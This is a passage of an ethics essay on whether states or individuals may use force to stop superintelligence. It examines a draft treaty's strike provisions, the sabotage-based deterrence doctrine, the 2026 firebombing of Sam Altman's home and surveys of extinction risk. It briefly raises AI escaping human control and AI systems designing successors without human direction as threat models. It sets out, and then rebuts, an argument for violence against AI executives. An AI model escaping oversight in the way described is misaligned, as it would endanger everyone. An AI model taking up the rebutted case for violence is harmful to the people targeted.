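- Any member state may act against a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that it is breaking the treaty's rules through work aimed at superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to.
- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", milder steps come first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
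- Permitted measures include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military action to destroy AI hardware or disable particular facilities.
- The attacker minimises harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources or for changing a government, and it must stop once the threat has ended.
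- At the start, or as soon as security permits, it publishes a statement that identifies the targets and sets out what would bring the operation to an end.
- Other members do not retaliate. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, reviews the action and may respond to misuse with penalties such as sanctions.

Most of these terms would be familiar to a just war theorist, and several are stricter than the standards followed by states that have bombed weapons programmes. The procedure is much weaker than the principles, because the draft makes it harder to inspect a suspected site than to bomb it. Before inspectors can enter, the Executive Council has to agree by consensus, and both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection have to approve the team. No member has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. A single member can decide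 to bomb the same site, and the council reviews the decision afterwards.

Article XII applies even to countries that never join the agreement or that leave it. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it can still be attacked afterwards. Scher and colleagues defend these severe terms by arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They also think that a deterrent works better when a treaty states it openly, and that an explicit article allows the treaty to limit force that states would use anyway.

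As precedents, the proposals cite the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries' air attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that powerful states sometimes use force against dangerous technology, but not that the force was justified. In each case, the country under attack had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

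### Sabotage between rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes how rivalry between states could restrain AI projects without a treaty. The three predict that a great power would not let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, or lose control of what it had built. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, perhaps by secretly degrading its training runs or by damaging its data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. They say they are describing a situation that states are already approaching, and they do not advocate attacks.

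That disclaimer covers only part of their argument. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes the original paper's prediction that rivals will threaten sabotage from its recommendation that we should make such a standoff more likely and more stable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) go beyond forecasting and make a moral judgement. They write that if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing their own successors without human direction, "disruption would clearly be warranted".

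Hendrycks and Khoja were answering critics, including Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. But they fail to separate two dangers that call for different judgements. If a superintelligence escaped human control, it would threaten everybody, including the people who built it. If it stayed under control, it would threaten mainly its owner's rivals, who would have a motive to sabotage it however safe it was. A state that attacks for that second reason is trying to preserve the balance of power, a traditional motive for preventive war, which Walzer rejects. Hendrycks and Khoja could argue that a state with superintelligence might disarm and destroy its rivals. That would be grave, but they offer no evidence that a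 particular government intends it.

Sabotage also differs from Yudkowsky's proposal in being partly secret. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it can deter a rival even if nobody knows who carried it out, and they regard some ambiguity about the limits as useful. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, had already objected that nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable trigger and on missiles that the other side can see coming. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly complains that *Superintelligence Strategy* never precisely defines what would set off an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that no country has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid must be to provoke retaliation, even though the threshold is unpublished, and that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable". They may be right that vague threats deter, but a court decides whether someone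 has broken a vague law before the punishment begins. A government that loses a data centre to an anonymous saboteur gets no such hearing and may not know what it did wrong.

### The rule a strike would break

Pilots who attack a data centre aim to destroy chips, so unlike the bomber crews sent to break German morale, they can succeed completely even if everyone gets out alive. A careful strike would therefore respect noncombatant immunity, though it might still kill a few dozen people. It would instead break the rule against attacking a state that has attacked nobody.

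Defenders of a strike can use this difference to argue that they don't need the doctrine of supreme emergency. Building a superintelligence without knowing how to control it looks as reckless as letting a nuclear plant leak across a border, and it endangers far more people. If most of the world has agreed on a ban and announced the penalty, and the strike targets a building, then it is a fairly restrained act of self-defence. This is the best argument for the proposal, much better than an appeal to the infinite value of the human future. However, it is only as strong as the evidence of danger, and no test can show whether an unfinished AI model will become uncontrollable as reliably as instruments can show whether a reactor is leaking.

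The people inside the building are another difficulty. Many of the people who run a data centre are electricians, cooling engineers and guards, while the researchers who design the models may work in another city or country. Scher and colleagues describe a possible case in which a company in one country has an employee in a second country who operates chips in a third. A strike would then hit the country with the least knowledge of the project, putting it in a position close to Norway's in 1940.

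Walzer allows attacks on munitions workers while they are in the factory, because they make what soldiers need to fight. A researcher who understands the warnings about superintelligence and carries on regardless might be liable to some defensive force for a different reason, which is that he knowingly helps to create the threat. An electrician at the same company is much less responsible, and a guard hardly at all. Even if some people at the company are liable to be killed, a strike on the building would mostly kill people who are not. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might extend the law of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. A trial would at least judge each person's own conduct. But Article XII of the draft introduces its list of measures with "such as", so it does not rule out killing researchers. Israel killed several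 Iranian nuclear scientists in the 2025 campaign that the draft cites as a precedent.

If the staff are not liable, their deaths are permissible only as side effects, and the attackers owe them the positive care that Walzer demands. Article XII requires less, because it makes the protection of civilians subject to the needs of the mission. An attacker could easily do more by telling the staff when to leave. The operators might use the delay to copy their model, which is a computer file, but they could not move thousands of chips and their cooling equipment in a few hours. If the ban is working everywhere else, they would have no other unmonitored cluster on which to continue the training. A warning would therefore do little to hinder the coalition's mission in the circumstances that Yudkowsky describes.

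### A government that does not believe the warning

The non-member state may sincerely think that the danger is imaginary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it exists only in theory and nobody has dealt with it. Sincere disbelief is therefore likely to be common, and it affects how much blame a government deserves. Ministers who privately share the fear and take the risk anyway are reckless. Ministers who have never looked into a danger that many leading scientists take seriously are negligent. Those who have studied the arguments and rejected them are much harder to fault, because experts disagree and the ministers may be right.

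We might answer that nobody may impose a risk of death on the whole world because of a private opinion, not even a government that turns out to be right, since the people it endangers never agreed to trust its judgement. But the same objection applies to the coalition, which would be imposing a risk of war on everyone because of its own opinion about AI, and the people who live near the data centre have not agreed to that either.

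A better complaint against the non-member is its refusal to allow inspection. A government that thinks its project is harmless has little to lose by admitting inspectors who protect its commercial secrets, and much to gain if inspection can prevent an attack. Refusing them would be wrong whichever side is right about superintelligence. The draft says the Executive Council may request information from non-members as well as members, so the coalition could also make a refusal of inspection a condition for using force, though Article XII does not require this.

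The non-member also has a fair complaint. American and Chinese companies have done most of the work that created the danger, and their governments would now be threatening to bomb a latecomer for continuing it. Rich countries face a similar objection when they propose to cool the planet after heating it. The objection does not make the latecomer's project any safer, but it does mean the coalition owes other countries a share of what safe AI can provide. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

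### Striking too early or too late

Extinction is grave enough to satisfy any version of Walzer's doctrine, but imminence is very hard to establish. Scher and colleagues argue that states have to stop a dangerous system before anyone finishes training it, since controlling how people use a finished system would be far more intrusive. Rendall and colleagues go further, saying that humans could stop a hostile superintelligence only before it became superintelligent. Yet as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The coalition may be too late if it waits until the danger is obvious, but if it attacks at the first breach, it may destroy a cluster that was years from threatening anyone.

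The draft errs toward acting too early. Its limit of 10²⁴ operations is below the estimated number used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Both models were publicly available in 2025 and had not caused a catastrophe. Article XII requires evidence that the work is aimed at superintelligence, so a country that trained a translation program somewhat above the limit would not automatically become a target. But governments seldom announce such an aim, so an attacker would have to infer it, largely from the size of the cluster and the secrecy around it.

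Scher and colleagues call these attacks pre-emptive, but on the usual distinction they are preventive, because the imminent event is a training run rather than a massacre. The reasoning is closer to Russell's case for threatening the Soviet Union, in which the danger lay years ahead but the last easy chance to avert it was about to pass. It differs in one helpful way: the coalition would demand only that a country give up one activity, whereas Russell wanted the Soviet Union to submit to a world government.

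Researchers also disagree about how much time would remain once AI systems began to design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers, thinks this process could finish in days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. They reply that most projections range from months to years, which may leave time to try something gentler than bombing. If Abecassis is right, states would have to attack before the process started, while the evidence was still weak. A strike can be both timely and well founded only if the process takes a length of time between these two estimates.

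There are many gentler measures. Frontier AI needs thousands of expensive chips. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the supply chain for these chips is so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. Saboteurs could cut a building's electricity without harming the people inside. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might install kill switches in their clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Such measures will not always work. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued to develop nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. But Article XII lets a state skip the milder steps when a situation is time-sensitive, and people who believe that AI advances very quickly will regard nearly every situation that way.

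### What a strike would achieve

A large data centre is an easy target. It holds hardware worth billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, it is hard to put underground. Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007, and neither attack started a war. Historians still disagree about whether the Iraqi raid delayed Saddam Hussein's weapons programme or drove it into secrecy. A similar raid on a small country with one illegal cluster would probably destroy the cluster, but not the knowledge of how to build another or any copies of the model stored elsewhere.

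How long destroying a data centre would delay superintelligence depends on whether the rest of the world has stopped developing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing a ban on others, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Without a ban, destroying a single data centre would therefore delay superintelligence by much less than six months. Yudkowsky makes the same point about private attackers, and it applies equally to a government that bombs a competitor while its own companies continue. If a global ban is in place, the rogue cluster may be the only one of its kind, and its owner may need years to smuggle in enough chips to replace it.

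Even then, the delay becomes harder to maintain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ a little over four years from now, so the rogue state could rebuild on a much smaller scale. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research. But a few people can do some of that research on ordinary computers, and an air force would be unable to find them.

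A delay is still worthwhile if researchers use it to learn how to control advanced AI. The draft would lift the restrictions only under conditions such as years of success in solving that problem and an established consensus that the solutions work. Until then, possibly for decades, states would have permission to strike, and they might use it more than once. In Walzer's permanent emergency, governments could only threaten nuclear attack, but in this one they could keep bombing.

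### The risk of nuclear war

Yudkowsky's claim that preventing extinction should rank above preventing nuclear war is reasonable as a comparison of outcomes, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors. But it does not settle what to do when both are only possible. The sentence in TIME weighs a risk of nuclear war against a risk of large training runs. A training run would cause extinction only if it produced a superintelligence that killed everyone, and a strike would have to prevent this rather than delay it by a few months. Each condition reduces the expected benefit of a strike.

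The answer also depends greatly on whom the coalition attacks. If a strike on North Korea carried a one in ten chance of a war that killed ten million people, the expected death toll would be one million. With eight billion people alive, reducing extinction risk by 0.0125 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation. If a strike on a major nuclear power carried the same chance of a war that killed five billion, the reduction would have to be 6.25 percentage points, 500 times as large. Both figures ignore the constraint against killing, so a threshold deontologist would require a considerably larger reduction. A strike on a small state could pass such a test if the fear of superintelligence is even roughly correct, but a strike on China, Russia or the United States would require a level of confidence about AI that few people claim.

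Yudkowsky could object that a coalition that backed down before every nuclear threat could not enforce its ban, because any country with nuclear weapons could build what it liked. This is a serious point about deterrence, and it explains why he wants the threat to be so clear. But the threat has to be one that the coalition should carry out if deterrence fails, and it is very doubtful that the coalition should carry it out against a large nuclear power. Even if bombing did not start a war, the bombed state could move its research to hidden sites, and other countries might leave an agreement whose enforcement had killed people. Either would bring back the unrestrained competition that the ban was meant to end.

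### Who decides

Yudkowsky's comparison with law is strong largely because he imagines the great powers making the threat together. Under Article XII, the members approve the rule together when they sign, but any one member that thinks it has credible evidence can decide to apply it. Ord's warning about independent groups applies here, because the member that most overestimates the danger is likely to strike first. That member may also dislike the target for other reasons, and the ban on pretexts will not restrain a government that has convinced itself that the danger is real.

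Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. That is true, but a treaty doesn't have to permit such action in advance or commit every other member not to retaliate. They also want disputes settled within hours or days, so that members can wait for a ruling before they act. If the Executive Council can rule that fast, it could vote before a strike as well as after one.

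A prior vote would help, but it would not make the judges impartial. At first the council would consist of the two countries with the largest AI industries and the strongest air forces, and they would be reviewing their own attacks. Unlike the citizens in Yudkowsky's comparison, non-members would have no vote and no court to appeal to. A commenter on his post accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but noted that states often make exceptions to their own rules. The remedy would be to require a body independent of the council, perhaps a panel of scientists from countries without large AI companies, to confirm the evidence before anyone attacks. This body would come close to the detached observer that Walzer's doctrine needs, and countries with a good case for a strike should be able to persuade it.

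### Whether states would do it

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments are close to fighting a preventive war over AI. States have fought such wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but superintelligence is still hypothetical, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined rival. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless from outside.

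In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves. Intelligence services cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side could misjudge how far ahead the other was. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and competition over AI would add to the danger of a war there. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a leading AI project, because Russia has little hope of competing by other means.

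In all of these cases the attacker acts from fear of a rival's power. Yudkowsky wants governments to fear the machines themselves, which would give them as much reason to stop their own projects as anyone else's. If governments had that fear, most would probably accept a ban, and they would seldom need to enforce it with bombs. A government that fears only its rivals might still cite the risk of extinction to justify destroying a competitor's data centre while keeping its own running.

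## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It briefly set an outside gate on fire and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors say he had travelled to the city to kill Altman. The proposals for bombing rogue data centres reserve force for governments, but anyone can adopt their premise that AI may kill everybody. After the attack, critics of the AI safety movement argued that people who accept this premise are logically committed to violence.

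### The charges and the defence

Much of the official account comes from a press release, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. It summarises a criminal complaint, whose allegations were then untested in court. According to the complaint, Moreno-Gama was carrying a document whose first part, "Your Last Warning", called for the killing of AI executives and their investors and listed names and addresses. In it he allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. A closing letter told Altman that if he survived, he should take this as a divine sign to redeem himself. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) quotes court documents in which he wrote of "our impending extinction".

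Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The U.S. Attorney said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. The state charges include attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and, according to the California television station KEYT, a security guard at the house. They carry from 19 years to life, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

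Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" and said that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had called his hotel on his behalf and who they thought might have been involved.

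At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. She also said that he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

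Reports also linked him to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI. PauseAI disavowed the attack. It told CNN that he had posted on its Discord server in the weeks before the attack, but that he was not a formal member and anyone can join the server. Duffy's CNN report, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*, also includes an account from a separate group, Stop AI. Earlier in the year, he had asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says that he stopped posting when told that it would. Neither group's account suggests that it encouraged an attack.

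If Ward is right about the psychosis, the case reveals little about how a person who fears extinction but reasons clearly will behave. Walzer lets a leader break a moral constraint only after close study and good advice, and only if his fear is not hysterical. If the prosecutors are right, Walzer's argument would still not justify the attack. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he distinguishes terrorists, who kill at random, from political assassins, who target particular officials for what they have done. He respects the assassins' restraint but denies that they can claim any rights, because whether an official is an oppressor is a matter of political judgement. Whether an AI executive endangers humanity is also a matter of judgement, and the executive, unlike those officials, does not hold public office.

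### From believing in extinction to using violence

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published after the attack, Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that opponents of AI regulation treat violence as the obvious consequence of his views. He says some of them taunted people who fear extinction for not resorting to violence, both before and after the attack. The argument behind the taunts needs at least five premises.

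1. Superintelligence will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. It is permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to kill a few people when this would prevent vastly more deaths.
3. Violence against AI companies or the people who run them would make extinction substantially less likely.
4. No peaceful method would do as well.
5. A private person may judge all of this alone and act on the judgement.

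Some critics conclude from these premises that believers who remain peaceful cannot be sincere. Others conclude that a belief with such terrible implications must be false. Yudkowsky mocks the second inference as an appeal to consequences, and he is right, because whether a machine can kill everyone does not depend on how frightened people might respond. The charge of insincerity is more interesting, but it fails if a believer rejects any of the other four premises.

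The first premise attracts the most attention but contributes the least to the argument. A high probability of extinction makes the situation worse without making any particular response useful. Yudkowsky compares this to a parent wondering how certain a child's cancer diagnosis must be before killing puppies is justified. The certainty doesn't matter, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. He also recalls that many people in 1945 expected the spread of nuclear weapons to end in nuclear war. They built an international system to limit that spread, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity.

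The argument depends mainly on its second, third and fifth premises. Consequentialists accept the second, absolutists reject it, and threshold deontologists accept it only when enough lives are at stake, as eight billion presumably would be. The third is a factual claim about the AI industry, and Yudkowsky devotes most of his essay to disputing it. The fifth conflicts with the just war requirement of legitimate authority.

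### Why Yudkowsky thinks violence could not stop AI

He argues that a ban on superintelligence achieves nothing unless it works everywhere, because a system built in Iceland could kill people in Texas. Attacking one person or company leaves the rest of the industry in place. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to shut it down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed, since the chip maker Nvidia already sells everything it can produce. If a researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

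Yudkowsky thinks that campaigners against superintelligence, unlike those against coal or cigarettes, cannot count each local success as a partial victory. In his view, closing 5 percent of AI research would only postpone everyone's death, not save 5 percent of humanity. The delay would be less than 5 percent of the remaining time, because doubling the number of researchers does not double the speed of research.

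Some readers who agreed with him thought that the puppies misrepresented the people he most needed to persuade. Someone who attacks an AI executive chooses his victim for a reason. He probably believes that the executive is helping to drive a race and that removing or frightening him would slow it down. One commenter suggested a better comparison, with a man who wants to end cancer and decides to bomb nuclear power plants. That man at least chose a target he associates with the disease, though he badly misunderstands its causes.

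The comparison also exposes a weakness in the essay, which is that Yudkowsky does not show that violence would have no effect. He allows that losing a researcher might delay the industry by some months. Another commenter, defending lawful local campaigns, observed that a few months might be enough to pass legislation or make progress on controlling AI. If so, delay has some value whatever causes it. The best answer is that an attack also makes a worldwide agreement harder to reach, because it frightens the politicians and the public whose support the agreement needs. This political prediction is plausible but needs evidence.

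### How violent movements fare

Yudkowsky writes that, according to statistics, movements committed to nonviolence are more likely to achieve their stated goals, especially in states with functioning police. He cites no study, and several readers asked for one. The best-known study, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. In 2006 the political scientist Max Abrahms found that 28 terrorist groups had achieved 7 percent of their policy objectives.

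These figures are only loosely relevant to AI. Most of the campaigns were far larger than anything a lone attacker could mount, and none sought a treaty on a technology. Movements may also turn to violence when their cause is already close to hopeless, and would then often fail whatever they did. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s is a closer match because it concerns public opinion in a democracy. He found that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans, while nonviolent ones increased support for the Democrats.

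One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had reviewed the research on protests a few months earlier. He thought there was an 80 percent chance that violent protest doesn't work, a 40 percent chance that it backfires, and a 90 percent chance that peaceful protest works. He relied partly on a 2021 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments and was unsure how well its results applied outside the laboratory. He also knew of no good direct evidence on mostly peaceful movements with a violent fringe, which is what the AI safety movement would be.

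Other readers thought the research was biased. They argued that a movement that wins by violence can later play the violence down in its own history, and that few academics want to publish a paper showing that violence works. One pointed to former members of the Weathermen, an American group that bombed government buildings in the 1970s, who went on to successful academic careers. Another replied that the members' careers are not evidence of whether the group achieved its aims. The American Revolution is a better counterexample, but the colonists had assemblies and an army, and they had no elected representatives in the government that ruled them.

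Yudkowsky also assumes that the attack harmed the wider movement, but the sociologist Doug McAdam gave Duffy some reason to doubt this. He said that, in social movements generally, radical outbursts have sometimes made the moderates more credible, and that opponents of AI were gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised the fringe. Yudkowsky is probably still right that the attack hurt the chances of an international ban, which depends far more on governments' trust than on publicity. But the evidence makes the harm less obvious than he claims, and someone who refrains from violence only because it fails would have to reconsider if McAdam is right.

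### If violence did work

Readers soon asked whether Yudkowsky would approve of terrorism if it could stop AI. According to one commenter, he said on Twitter that he would not and linked to his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". In it, he argues that people evolved a tendency to persuade themselves that harming others or seizing power would be for the common good. He concludes that they should therefore refuse to kill innocent people even when their reasoning seems to favour it. He allows that a mind without this flaw might be right to kill one person to save five.

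This gives Yudkowsky a rule that does not depend on whether a given attack would succeed, but it rests on human unreliability and barely addresses what the attacker owes the victim. Other people in AI safety said that trying to murder Altman is evil for the same reasons that murder usually is, but they doubted that this would persuade someone already considering it. That may explain why the 2026 essay concentrates on whether violence would work. But as one sympathetic commenter noted, a long argument that terrorism would fail makes ordinary readers uneasy when they expect to hear that it is wrong.

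The victims' own claims are a more direct reason against the attack. The security guard at Altman's house, Altman's husband and his young son had no part in deciding how OpenAI builds its models, and no theory of self-defence makes such people liable to attack. Altman's position is more complicated, because someone who recklessly endangers others can lose part of his protection against defensive force. But he was running a lawful business whose dangers experts dispute, and on most accounts of self-defence, force against him would be permissible only if it were necessary to avert the threat. Anyone who wanted to stop him could still campaign, sue, vote or lobby. Yudkowsky reports, for example, that supporters of a national ban on data centres added a restriction on chip exports after he told them the ban would not protect Americans from AI built abroad.

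Fairness is another reason to reject the fifth premise. Some people believe that advanced AI will cure diseases that now kill millions, and one reader replied to Yudkowsky that without AI everyone reading him would be dead within a century. If each of us may kill based on our own estimate of what threatens humanity, then someone with that belief may kill the leaders of PauseAI for delaying the cure. A person who fears extinction could hardly accept this, even from someone whose estimates were as careful as his own. People who disagree about the future can live together safely only if nobody claims the right to kill on private judgement.

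An opponent can always stipulate a case in which killing one person would certainly save everybody and nothing else would. An absolutist would still say the killing is wrong. A threshold deontologist would probably permit it, and so could not say that private killing is wrong in every imaginable case. This matters little in practice, because no private person has ever known that a killing would save everybody from AI and that nothing else would, and someone who feels certain of it should ask why so few others agree.

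### Predictable force and the state

Yudkowsky's other argument against private attacks uses the same comparison with law that he uses to defend airstrikes. He grants that all law ultimately rests on violence, but says people can avoid a state's force by obeying its rules, while private attackers add dangers that nobody can predict. He wants Altman to fear only his country, state, county and city, as before, but with a law that forbids everyone, Altman included, from building a superintelligence.

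If the complaint is accurate, the document entitled "Your Last Warning" was still in its author's possession when police arrested him after the firebomb had struck, so Altman could not have obeyed it. Even if Altman had received it earlier, he could not have known whether resigning would satisfy the author, or whether other people would follow with other demands.

The commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* who objected that states make exceptions to their own rules also denied that only states can punish predictably. He argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament upheld norms that the king was breaking, and that the American colonists defended their revolution similarly. Another reader, writing from Russia, said the government drafts some laws so broadly that everybody breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever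 they like, including people who try to obey the law.

Most of this objection is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because he limits it to well-functioning states and says that not all actual countries qualify. The objection does show that he values states as the usual source of public, learnable rules, which stateless movements with broad support may sometimes provide too. But the example of Parliament does not help a lone attacker. Parliament debated its grievances openly, represented at least part of the country and could negotiate a settlement. A man acting alone can do none of this, and nobody can hold him to any terms he announces.

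One reader asked what people should do if the law refuses to act, given how much money technology companies can spend on lobbying. Yudkowsky's distinction does not resolve this, because a legislature that refuses to ban superintelligence is applying its rules predictably, even though he thinks the refusal could lead to everyone's death. His remaining arguments are his claim that violence would not help and his older rule against trusting ourselves when we think it would. This is an uncomfortable position, but it does not support the fifth premise, since losing a political argument does not give a person the authority to kill those who won it.

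### Warning and incitement

People also disputed whether those who warn of extinction bear some responsibility for the attack. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told the San Francisco Standard that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making AI models reflect human values, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and implying that they should not voice their concerns. Duffy reports that Wolfe softened his view of the interview after reading Lehane's full remarks. Altman suggested in a post that a critical profile in The New Yorker might have played a part, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty Plea* (2026). He also wrote in the post that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

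A harsher version of the charge calls such warnings "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence by some unknown listener more likely without directing it. The worry is reasonable up to a point, because if thousands of people hear that a few named executives are about to kill their children, it is foreseeable that one listener may be unstable enough to act. Yudkowsky accepts that the movement's leaders should ask their followers to remain peaceful, and says that they do. But he argues that they cannot be expected to succeed every time, given how common mental illness is, and that public debate should not stop because one disturbed person might react badly to it.

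He adds that silence would be especially harmful now. He writes that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos has found critical security flaws in every operating system and browser, so AI is already as potentially dangerous as a hostile state. Even if he is wrong about this, a rule against discussing extinction would silence many people besides activists, including Altman, who signed a public statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

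The five premises help distinguish a warning from an incitement. Someone who says that superintelligence will probably kill everyone asserts only the first premise. Someone who says that an executive's death would save lives, or that real believers would not wait for the law, supplies the others. The argument that belief in extinction implies violence also supplies them. Critics who make this argument mean it as a criticism, but a frightened listener who already accepts the first premise may hear it as advice. If speakers must consider their least stable listeners, these critics should be at least as careful as the people they criticise.

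People in the movement have not always been careful in how they talk about violence either. Stop AI says that it removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" in 2025. In a 2023 podcast, Yudkowsky imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a computing cluster. He later withdrew the remark.

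It is hard to say how much talk of extinction contributed to the attack. If the court documents are accurate, it shaped what the accused wrote, but the defence attributes his actions to psychosis. Anger about AI also has other sources. Three days before the attack, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note reading "no data centers", after the city had approved one in his district. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, fears that darker movements could arise if peaceful ones do not stay active. Suppressing lawful warnings would increase that danger by making it easier to believe the fourth premise, that no peaceful method is left.

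## Disputed probabilities and the risk of false alarms

When the British government considered bombing German cities in 1940, it could observe the threat directly. Germany had conquered Poland, Norway, the Low Countries and France in less than a year. The government might be wrong about whether Britain would hold out or whether bombing would help, but nobody doubted that the German army existed or that it meant to win. Ministers could also learn of their mistakes fairly quickly, and by the summer of 1942 Churchill could see that the danger had eased.

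Anyone who wants to use force against an AI company has to rely on a forecast about a machine that nobody has built. If the forecast is wrong, the attackers will have killed people over a threat that never existed. The mistake may never become clear, because if humanity survives, the attackers can claim to have saved it. If nobody attacks, the people most worried about AI expect conclusive proof of the danger to come too late to prevent it. Russell's prediction of nuclear war failed, but it took decades for anyone to be sure of that.

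### What people have estimated

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, produces the survey figures that people quote most often. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 10 percent replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 2023 survey.

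The answers varied widely. The American writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 percent, with some answers as high as 100. The question also combines human extinction with survival under the rule of machines, so researchers who expect different outcomes could give the same number. Someone who agrees with Shue that the loss of independence is not a supreme emergency would need to know which outcome the researchers had in mind.

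Other surveys use a lower threshold than extinction. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The corresponding chances by 2030 were 0.08 percent and 1 percent. The institute's summary gives no sample size. A disaster that only just met the survey's definition would kill about 800 million people and leave more than seven billion alive.

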